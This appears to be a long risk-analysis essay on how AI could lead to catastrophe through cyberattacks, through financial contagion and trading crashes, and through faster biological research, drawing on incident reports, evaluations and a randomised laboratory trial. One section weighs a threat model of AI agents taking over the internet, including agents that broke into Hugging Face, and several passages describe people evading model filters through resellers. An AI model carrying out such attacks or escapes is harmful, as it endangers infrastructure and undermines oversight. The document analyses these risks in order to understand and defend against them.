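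Cyberattacks appear to be coming first. On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected the first signs of what its spokesperson called an "AI-generated cyber campaign". *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the campaign disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Investigators found no broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The EU's security team reportedly traced the attack to ARTEX, a freely available program that uses a language model to run attacks largely on its own.

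More cases followed. On 25 November Canada discovered a breach of its online export permit system, which it restored three days later, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). In the same week Italy and Switzerland warned of autonomous attacks on organisations in critical sectors. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools had enabled an attack on the country's welfare and pensions department that forced some services offline. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX.

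The public accounts don't make clear how much of the work in these attacks people did themselves. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada did not name the attackers or say whether they had taken anything. "AI-enabled" could describe an agent that planned the whole operation or a person who used AI to scan for weak points. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), a warning to Canadian organisations, groups both kinds of tool together.

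AI-assisted attacks are rising. The NCSC received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from victims who have started to look for signs of AI, but probably not all of it, because a free tool was spreading among attackers at the same time.

None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone or to have cost anything near $1 billion. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Spies want to stay hidden and criminals want victims who can still pay, so neither group gains from wrecking a country's computers. More frequent attacks by the same people for the same reasons would therefore cause a great deal of serious harm before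 they caused a catastrophe.

### What would turn intrusions into a catastrophe?

The best historical measure of the damage a cyberattack can do is NotPetya, which needed no AI. In June 2017 hackers put malicious software into an update of a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. The software spread by itself between machines, destroyed data wherever it ran, and within hours reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

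That is ten times California's financial threshold and a tenth of the $100 billion that counts as catastrophic in the MIT study, so a single cyberattack can cross the lower threshold. The attack caused no known mass casualties.

NotPetya did so much damage because its victims shared software. Suppose break-ins at 1,000 companies cost each company $5 million. If a hundred gangs carry them out separately over a year, the total is $5 billion, but no single incident comes near the $1 billion threshold. If one attacker exploits a flaw in a payroll program that all 1,000 companies use, the same damage is a single incident at five times the threshold. AI could make such an event more likely by finding flaws in widely used programs that human experts have missed for years. It could also let a small group manage break-ins at thousands of organisations at once, which used to require a large staff.

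Deaths are more likely if attackers reach power and water control systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency expects Russia, China or another hostile state to be responsible. Many energy companies still run old equipment that was not designed to connect to the internet, and some of it is hard to repair or cannot support modern security.

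AISI's tests provide a little evidence about this. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so its failure doesn't show what it could do to industrial equipment. The newer version completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts. Like The Last Ones, Cooling Tower was a small network without defenders, so completing it doesn't show that a model could black out a city.

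The disruption from an attack would also have to last. Hospitals have generators, and engineers can often run pumps and switches by hand. A one-day blackout might kill more than 50 people, which would meet California's threshold, but a million deaths would probably require weeks without power or clean water over a large area. That might happen if attackers physically damaged equipment that takes months to replace, or kept breaking in as fast as engineers restored the service. States have the means to attempt this but also have reason to fear retaliation. War would change how they weigh that risk, as it did in the case of NotPetya.

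The remaining condition is **slow repair**. More than three months before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had issued an update for one of the main flaws it used, but many organisations had not installed it. Faster repair would have left NotPetya fewer places to start, though the update alone would not have stopped it because it had other ways to spread.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

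The same models can also help defenders find and repair flaws. AISI notes that defenders using recent models have already reported significant advances in finding flaws. Defenders also have several advantages over attackers. A software maker can search its own source code before release, and it may get the newest closed models while attackers are still trying to get around the models' safeguards. Each repair protects every customer who installs it, and a program that nobody changes has a limited number of flaws. In the long run, AI could make well-maintained software much harder to attack than it is now.

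Defenders benefit from the length of an attack too. An attacker inside a network may need dozens of steps, and a defender has to notice only one of them. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones independently carried a 3 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting the attack at some point would be 62 per cent (1 − 0.97^32). If better evasion halved the chance of detection at each step, the overall chance would fall to 38 per cent. This is why Irregular's finding that evasion has hardly improved is one of the more reassuring results, and why AISI's plan to add active defenders to its ranges is important.

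Detecting an attack helps only if someone responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would fit between one working day and the next. An office that checks its security alerts each morning might learn of such an attack only after losing control of its network.

Repair is the weaker part of the optimistic case, because each organisation still has to test and install the fixes that AI helps to write. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they can't be repaired or monitored. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy technology chief, acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Organisations that have ignored it for years are unlikely to follow it everywhere within months.

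Much of the danger seems to predate AI. According to the NCSC, 88 per cent of incidents in large organisations began through one of four familiar routes, such as phishing or the misuse of genuine accounts. Richard Horne, who heads the agency, blames years of neglected maintenance and missing basic protections more than AI. Ordinary security measures would therefore stop many AI-assisted attacks. But where those measures are missing, attackers don't need a brilliant model to do harm, and can use a cheaper one to find old weaknesses in more places.

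A large software company with a security team and early access to frontier models may well gain more from AI than its attackers do, but a small hospital or water company with old equipment probably gains less. Catastrophic harm is more likely to start with organisations like the hospital or water company, unless attackers can turn a trusted supplier's software against its customers, as the NotPetya attackers did.

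### The lag of openly released models

Attackers can use a closed model only through its developer, who can refuse requests and ban accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. The delay before open models match closed ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

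AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that delay at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short-task comparison more because it is based on many more tests. But the longer delay may be more relevant to whole attacks.

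Open models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Someone attacking thousands of badly protected targets might prefer 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model to one with Claude for about the same price.

Whether four months is long enough depends on how fast an organisation installs repairs. Suppose a software maker uses a new closed model to find a flaw in week 2 and issues a repair in week 4. An open model that can find the same flaw appears in week 17. An online shop that installs repairs within a fortnight is safe by week 6. A water company that can stop its pumps for maintenance only once a year may have to wait until week 56, which leaves it exposed for 39 weeks. Attacks may come sooner, because attackers can learn of the flaw from the published repair.

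The lag may also change. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Early evidence suggests they did not repeat it immediately. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent frontier models in July. Only about three months had passed since the jump, so this result is consistent with a lag of four to seven months.

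If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that British officials also think open models may have comparable skills in 2027. By then OpenAI and its competitors will probably have stronger models for defenders to use, but defenders will need to have fixed the flaws, not just found them.

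Even a long lag between closed and open models would not remove the risk. The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach both relied on closed models, despite their safeguards. A well-funded state could also train its own model or steal one.

### Could agents take over the internet?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI agents could take over the internet. This is a forecast, and nothing so far comes close to it. Yann LeCun would presumably reject it, given his view of takeover fears. Haigh's comments on Zero Energy suggest a more specific objection, though he was not answering Amodei. He cautioned that the test does not show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

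To take over much of the internet, agents would have to break into a very large number of systems, keep running without their owner's support, and return faster than people could remove them. There is now fairly good evidence that agents can break into small networks without active defenders, but the evidence for the other two abilities is poor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost most of their computing power when OpenAI's test runs ended. A frontier model needs specialised chips that ordinary office computers and home routers lack, so most of the machines that agents broke into could not run copies of the model attacking them.

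Agents could get around this by running in a few hacked or rented datacentres and controlling other machines from there. Defenders would then have only a few sites to shut down, if they could find them and the owners cooperated. Smaller open models need less hardware and would be harder to eliminate, but they are worse at breaking in. This trade-off will weaken as smaller models improve.

A less complete takeover seems more plausible. Agents might control many neglected machines for weeks, while governments and companies took their own services offline to protect them. The European Commission and Canada have already taken systems offline as a precaution. If thousands of organisations had to do so in the same week, the lost business could exceed $1 billion, even if the agents did very little damage.

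## Could harm first appear in the financial system?

Finance could suffer early harm in two ways. An attacker could disable payments, clearing or a supplier that many firms share. Banks can't easily take their systems offline as a precaution, because customers and other banks need money from them every day. Trading software could also cause a crash without an attacker, because many firms' models sell at once or because firms deploy new strategies faster than their risk staff can test them. The evidence for the attack route is stronger, but that harm would start as a cyberattack before it became a financial crisis.

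### How an outage becomes a run

Banks pay one another throughout the day, and each relies on incoming payments to cover its outgoing ones. Suppose a bank has to pay £10 billion today, expects to receive £9.5 billion, and holds £2 billion in cash. That cash is normally more than enough to cover the gap. But if a software supplier to several other banks has an outage and none of the £9.5 billion arrives, the bank is £8 billion short, even though it has made no loss.

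A bank that doesn't receive the payments it expected can borrow the difference, sell bonds or delay its own payments. A delay passes the shortage on to whoever was expecting the money. Lenders can't tell from outside whether a late payment means broken software or a failing bank, so they may keep their cash. If the bank sells bonds in a hurry, the price falls and other owners of those bonds make losses. Depositors who hear about the missed payments then have a reason to withdraw their money before everyone else does, and such a run can make a sound bank fail within a day.

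Clearing houses can spread the problem too. They stand between buyers and sellers, guarantee both sides of each trade, and collect cash from their members to cover possible losses. If a member's systems are down and it misses a payment, the clearing house has to decide whether to treat it as a default. If it does, a technical fault could force the sale of the member's positions.

The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out three scenarios for how AI hacking ability could affect finance. In the best scenario, defenders stay ahead and the main burden is constant patching. In the middle one, large firms protect themselves, but a problem with a smaller supplier, shared software or a telecoms company disrupts several institutions at once. In the worst, unrepaired flaws pile up, and disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement. The middle scenario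 seems to fit best with what we know about cyber defence, since large organisations with security teams are likely to gain more from AI than small ones.

Patching can also cause outages without any attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported 26 flaws in its products in May 2026, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and AI models found most of them. Suppose one software change in 10,000 causes a serious outage. A bank that makes 500 changes a year then has about a 5 per cent chance of one. If it has to make 5,000, the chance is 39 per cent. The Bank of England expects faster patching to cause more errors and disruption in all three scenarios.

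### Crashes without an attacker

Markets can usually absorb one fund's sales because other investors are buying. Suppose fifty funds each have a 10 per cent chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, sixteen or more will sell on the same day about once in 57,000 trading days, or more than 200 years. If they all follow the same model, all fifty will sell together one day in ten. Real funds are somewhere between these two cases, and a shared model matters most when prices are already falling.

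The other danger is poor testing. If AI helps a firm's researchers propose 50 strategies a month instead of 5, and its risk staff can properly test only 10, the firm must either hold back 40 strategies or test less thoroughly. If it holds them back, a competitor that tests less will get to market first.

An accident on 6 May 2010, before today's AI, shows how fast ordinary trading software can do damage. American share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which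 raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

Buy orders for the contract fell to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The main share indices dropped a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their values moments earlier. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing fake orders, which they said had contributed to the crash.

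A faulty software update ruined Knight Capital, an American trading firm, in 2012. A technician failed to install the new software on one of eight servers, which still held old code that the firm no longer used. On 1 August the new system accidentally activated that code. The SEC found that Knight had received 212 small customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill them. The firm lost over $460 million. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

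The 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital's 2012 trading failure both involved simple rules that their owners understood in principle. More capable AI might have noticed the absurd prices in the first case or the missing update in the second. But it could also write and install more software than anyone has time to check, and a single faulty installation was enough to cause Knight's failure.

### What would faster research do for traders?

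Trading offers some of the same kind of quick feedback that helps AI learn to program. A firm can test a strategy on ten years of past prices in minutes, and a live trade can show a profit or loss within seconds.

Testing a trading strategy on past prices is less reliable than testing software, though. If an AI system tries 10,000 worthless strategies, and each has a 1 per cent chance of looking good on past prices by luck, about 100 will pass. A system that works ten times as fast gives risk staff ten times as many false successes to weed out. Past prices also don't show how other traders would react to the new strategy's orders.

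Even a strategy that works can earn only a limited amount. Suppose an AI system finds a share that is 10 cents too cheap, and every 10,000 shares bought push the price up by 1 cent. After 100,000 shares, the bargain is gone. The system has paid an average of 5 cents above the starting price, so it can make at most $5,000, however capable it is. If ten firms find the same bargain, they have to share that $5,000, or the fastest takes most of it.

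Competition and limited market depth make a runaway increase in trading profits unlikely. But they don't make markets safer, because firms with shrinking margins have reasons to trade faster, borrow more or cut testing.

### What authorities know about AI trading

According to the Bank of England, trading firms appear to use their more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. The firms have trouble predicting what these systems will do and setting reliable limits on them. The focus on lower-risk work is somewhat reassuring about the risk of AI agents selling at the same time, but less so about testing, because AI that only helps with research and coding can still increase the number of strategies awaiting approval.

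Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports results from a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. Only 105 firms answered the full survey, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), so 2 per cent is about two firms. The results describe only the firms that took part and don't show how much money their agents controlled.

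Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs in October 2025 that he saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of ready buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. But Hall had already raised collusion and amplified shocks in a 2024 speech, so the later warning alone is not evidence that agents have started to behave this way.

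Central banks are trying to get better evidence by experiment. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market, and researchers compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules. The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. At that point the BIS had released the design but no results.

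*From prompts to payments* describes an experiment on a narrower task, in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash for payments in a simulation. The agent completed a series of tasks quickly and coherently, and referred unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person. These results are encouraging for everyday work, but a test of one agent managing its own bank's cash can't show how hundreds of agents would behave in a panic.

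A payment system has to produce one certain result, but an AI system can produce different outputs from the same instruction. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has identified this problem, and the Bank of England repeats it. AI agents acting for customers could also move deposits faster, which would leave a bank less time to find cash during a run.

### The response to Mythos

The financial industry was already worried about cyber risk before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a Bank of England survey earlier that year, 82 per cent of respondents put cyberattack among the five biggest risks to Britain's financial system. Within about a week of the release, MPs published a letter in which the Bank rejected their charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)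 reports that the Bank was running scenarios and simulations, including tests of whether trading agents would herd.

In May the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury told financial firms to find and repair flaws faster, check their suppliers, control access and prepare to recover from disruption. Firms, regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre met through an industry group, which issued guidance in June. The Bank also began considering whether important firms need emergency facilities, such as a stand-in system that provides a minimum service or an isolated site where they can rebuild their computer systems from scratch.

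The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, reached a similar view. In August its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability* reports that he also warned about dependence on a few technology providers and about countries with no system for managing the release of advanced models. The US government had at one point restricted Mythos to American nationals, which may have slowed its spread to attackers but would also have kept it from many foreign banks that wanted it for defence.

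These measures focus on the attack route, which seems the right priority because AI's hacking skill is well documented, while the evidence on AI trading is thin.

### The brakes

Finance has several ways to stop or undo harm. During the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange broke the cycle of selling, and prices began to recover. A pause works well when software is reacting to software, but it helps less when the bad news is real, and firms that need cash can't raise it by selling while the market is closed.

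Central banks can lend to banks that are sound but short of cash. In the earlier example, a loan of £8 billion against the bank's bonds would stop the crisis before it spread. But the central bank has to know that the borrower is sound, and both banks need working systems to move the money and the bonds. If an attack has corrupted the bank's records, nobody may know what it owns or owes. Many investment funds, insurers and other non-banks can't borrow from a central bank directly, and non-banks hold about half of the world's financial assets.

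Authorities can sometimes cancel transactions. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010, but they cancelled Knight's trades in only a handful of the 154 stocks it had traded. Payments are harder to undo because the recipient may already have spent the money. Financial authorities have not yet settled who should bear the loss when an AI agent makes a mistaken payment.

A financial accident is easier to contain than an epidemic because exchanges can halt trading, and biology has no equivalent. Trading halts and emergency loans help least when an attack destroys records or keeps a shared system offline for days, because they cannot repair computers.

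### Origin or channel?

Finance is more likely to enlarge a catastrophe that begins elsewhere than to start one. An attack on a clearing house, for example, would depend on hacking skill, and financial links would then spread the damage to firms that were not hacked.

Trouble at an AI company could spread in much the same way. Big technology companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 to build AI datacentres, as Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Hedge funds have also borrowed heavily to buy shares. If a serious breach forced an AI company to suspend its best models for months, its shares might fall, and funds that had borrowed to buy them might have to sell government bonds to repay their lenders. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* found that existing weaknesses had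 amplified some recent market moves, but that little stress had spread between markets.

A crash that no attacker caused would truly originate in the financial system. Another loss the size of Knight's is quite plausible, and would be serious for the firm but not catastrophic for anyone else. Much of the $460 million Knight lost went to the traders on the other side, so society lost less than that. Whether a larger crash counts as a catastrophe depends on whether paper losses count. A 1 per cent fall in a $50 trillion market erases $500 billion on paper, well above the $100 billion threshold in the MIT study, even if prices recover within the hour. If only lasting losses count, the crash would have to continue after trading halts or cause firms to fail.

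The link between accelerated AI research and such a crash is mostly conjecture. Showing it would require evidence that better AI researchers also produce better trading systems, that firms then deploy strategies faster than they can test them, and that the resulting systems sell at the same time when markets are under stress. The Bank's survey measures how many firms use agents, but not how quickly strategies go from idea to live trading. Firms have little reason to publish that information, because a strategy loses value when competitors learn about it.

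## How much does laboratory work slow the path to biological harm?

A trading strategy can go from idea to live market in a day, but a biological project has to wait for living things to grow, which probably adds months to any attempt to cause harm with a disease. So far, AI has mainly shortened the computer work before and after that wait. The delay matters least for people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

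### The research cycle

Biologists usually work in a cycle. They design a change to a cell, protein or virus, make the change, test its effect, and use the result to decide what to try next.

| Stage | What AI shortens | What keeps its own pace |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Reading papers, searching databases, proposing candidates | Very little |
| Make | Choosing materials, writing instructions for people or robots | Production and delivery of DNA, growth of cells |
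| Test | Planning measurements, reading images | The time an effect takes to appear in cells or animals |
| Learn | Analysing data, choosing the next experiment | Very little |

Suppose one round takes ten weeks, with two for design, six for making and testing, and two for learning. A project that needs five rounds takes 50 weeks. If AI makes design and learning ten times as fast, a round takes 6.4 weeks and the project takes 32. If AI also chose experiments well enough to reduce the number of rounds to two, the project would take under 13 weeks. Needing fewer rounds would therefore save the most time, but the timing formula leaves this out.

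To save rounds of experiments, a model has to predict how they will turn out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of this ability called Bio-Probe. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. This is a good idea, but the sample is small. If each result were a yes or no, someone tossing a coin would get 14 or more of the 21 right about one time in ten.

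### A trial with 153 beginners

AI models have done very well on written biology questions for some time. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Those scores did not show whether a model could help a beginner in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, using what they call the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

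The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

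The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

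Chance could also explain why the trial found no larger difference between participants with and without AI. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in its commentary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result when so few succeed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

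In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

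In a later analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 beginners would succeed without AI, the central estimate means 28 would succeed with it. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so AI could also have reduced their chance of success.

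The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It doesn't show how much AI helps experts, or teams that share the work. A real project would be harder in some ways, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the DNA work, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined group could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

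### Would newer models help more?

Models that beat experts on written tests gave beginners little help in the laboratory, partly because the work takes practical skill. Both the AI users and the internet group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to keep a sample clean. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

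The models' mistakes also played a part. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group sent in its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things. The research groups SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

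If lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in the trial, better chatbots will change little until people get their help through video, augmented reality or robots, but if it was wrong advice, each new model should help more. Both probably played a part, so 2026 models will probably give more uplift than the trial found, though less than their test scores imply. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Beginners may also get better at using AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although heavier users did no better than lighter ones.

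Newer models do make fewer mistakes on this kind of work. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model succeeded at 37.7 per cent of genomic data tasks on the first try, up from 16.7 per cent for version 5.5. On tasks contributed by working scientists, the score rose from 44.0 to 61.3 per cent. These are OpenAI's own figures, measured at the model's highest reasoning setting. A beginner who relied on the model for genomic analysis would still get more wrong answers than right ones.

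Besides chatbots, beginners can now use AI agents, which can run specialised biology programs that beginners would not know how to use themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, warns that an agent using these tools may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the agent and the tools separately.

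### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making existing weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In June 2026 it said it would treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same classification in July. It did the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

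Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is partly a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the trial. Nobody has shown that a beginner with Mythos 5 could make a known weapon, but Anthropic decided it could no longer rule this out confidently enough to release the model without strong safeguards.

Anthropic also reworded CB-2 during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Now a model crosses it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, though its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". The new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model might greatly help a moderately resourced team without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

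In November Anthropic again judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, fell short of CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the results of an exercise that gave teams 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One task concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, Mythos 5.2 apparently made this work more than seven times as fast. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

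The model made planning much faster without making the plans likely to work. Thezvi agrees that the result falls short of the CB-2 threshold but wants Anthropic to specify what score would cross it. The request is fair because the scores keep rising, and a company that sets the limit only after seeing a result can always set it just above that result.

OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". It is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra biology training, but it refuses fewer questions and is available only to organisations OpenAI approves. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores 85 per cent on this test if refusals are counted as correct answers to allow for knowledge the model withholds, which is above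 OpenAI's 80 per cent marker for "High". OpenAI notes that such tests measure particular skills and do not fully assess a model's ability to cause harm.

Anthropic handles access similarly. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for Mythos. At both companies, then, the company's control over access is a large part of what keeps a beginner from the model's full biological ability, and a thief or an open-weight competitor could remove that barrier.

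### People who already have laboratories

The trial studied beginners, but in practice working scientists have worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

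The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to change a virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. A military research institute was to do the work. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator also built a system that used other companies' more permissive models for questions Claude would refuse.

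In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. But the researcher's data suggested that the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus. A group with samples has already done much of the slow work that a beginner would still have to do.

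The third case best shows the effect on speed. A customer of another hidden reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The filters allowed the request because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved designing toxins by computer, mostly for medical purposes. The filters also allowed most of this work, because Anthropic designed them to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds.

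Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the cases as evidence that such institutions want its models and evade its controls to get them, but says they do not show that Claude is making a biological threat imminent.

That reading seems fair. A state laboratory already has equipment, staff and often samples, so its remaining delay comes from the making and testing in each round of experiments. AI does not yet do that work, but it can give the staff more well-planned experiments to choose from and take over some of the paperwork.

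### Can AI speed up making and testing?

Several experiments show AI producing designs that work in the laboratory. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets and succeeded with 14. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, but Anthropic published the results itself, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that some of the strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result. Tight binding is an early step towards a drug, and most of the tests a drug needs come later.

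The same work included a test of the learning stage. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's chemical measurements and a two-sentence prompt. The model finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and closely matched the laboratory's figure for purity, 96.4 per cent compared with 96.33. The laboratory had already made the compounds and run the instruments, so the model shortened only the analysis.

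Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have also used AI models trained on DNA to write the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 infected and killed their target, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A success rate of about one in twenty is impressive for whole genomes, but it means the designs still need to be tested. Testing was fairly easy here because these viruses have tiny genomes and kill bacteria within hours. An animal experiment takes weeks and costs far more for each design.

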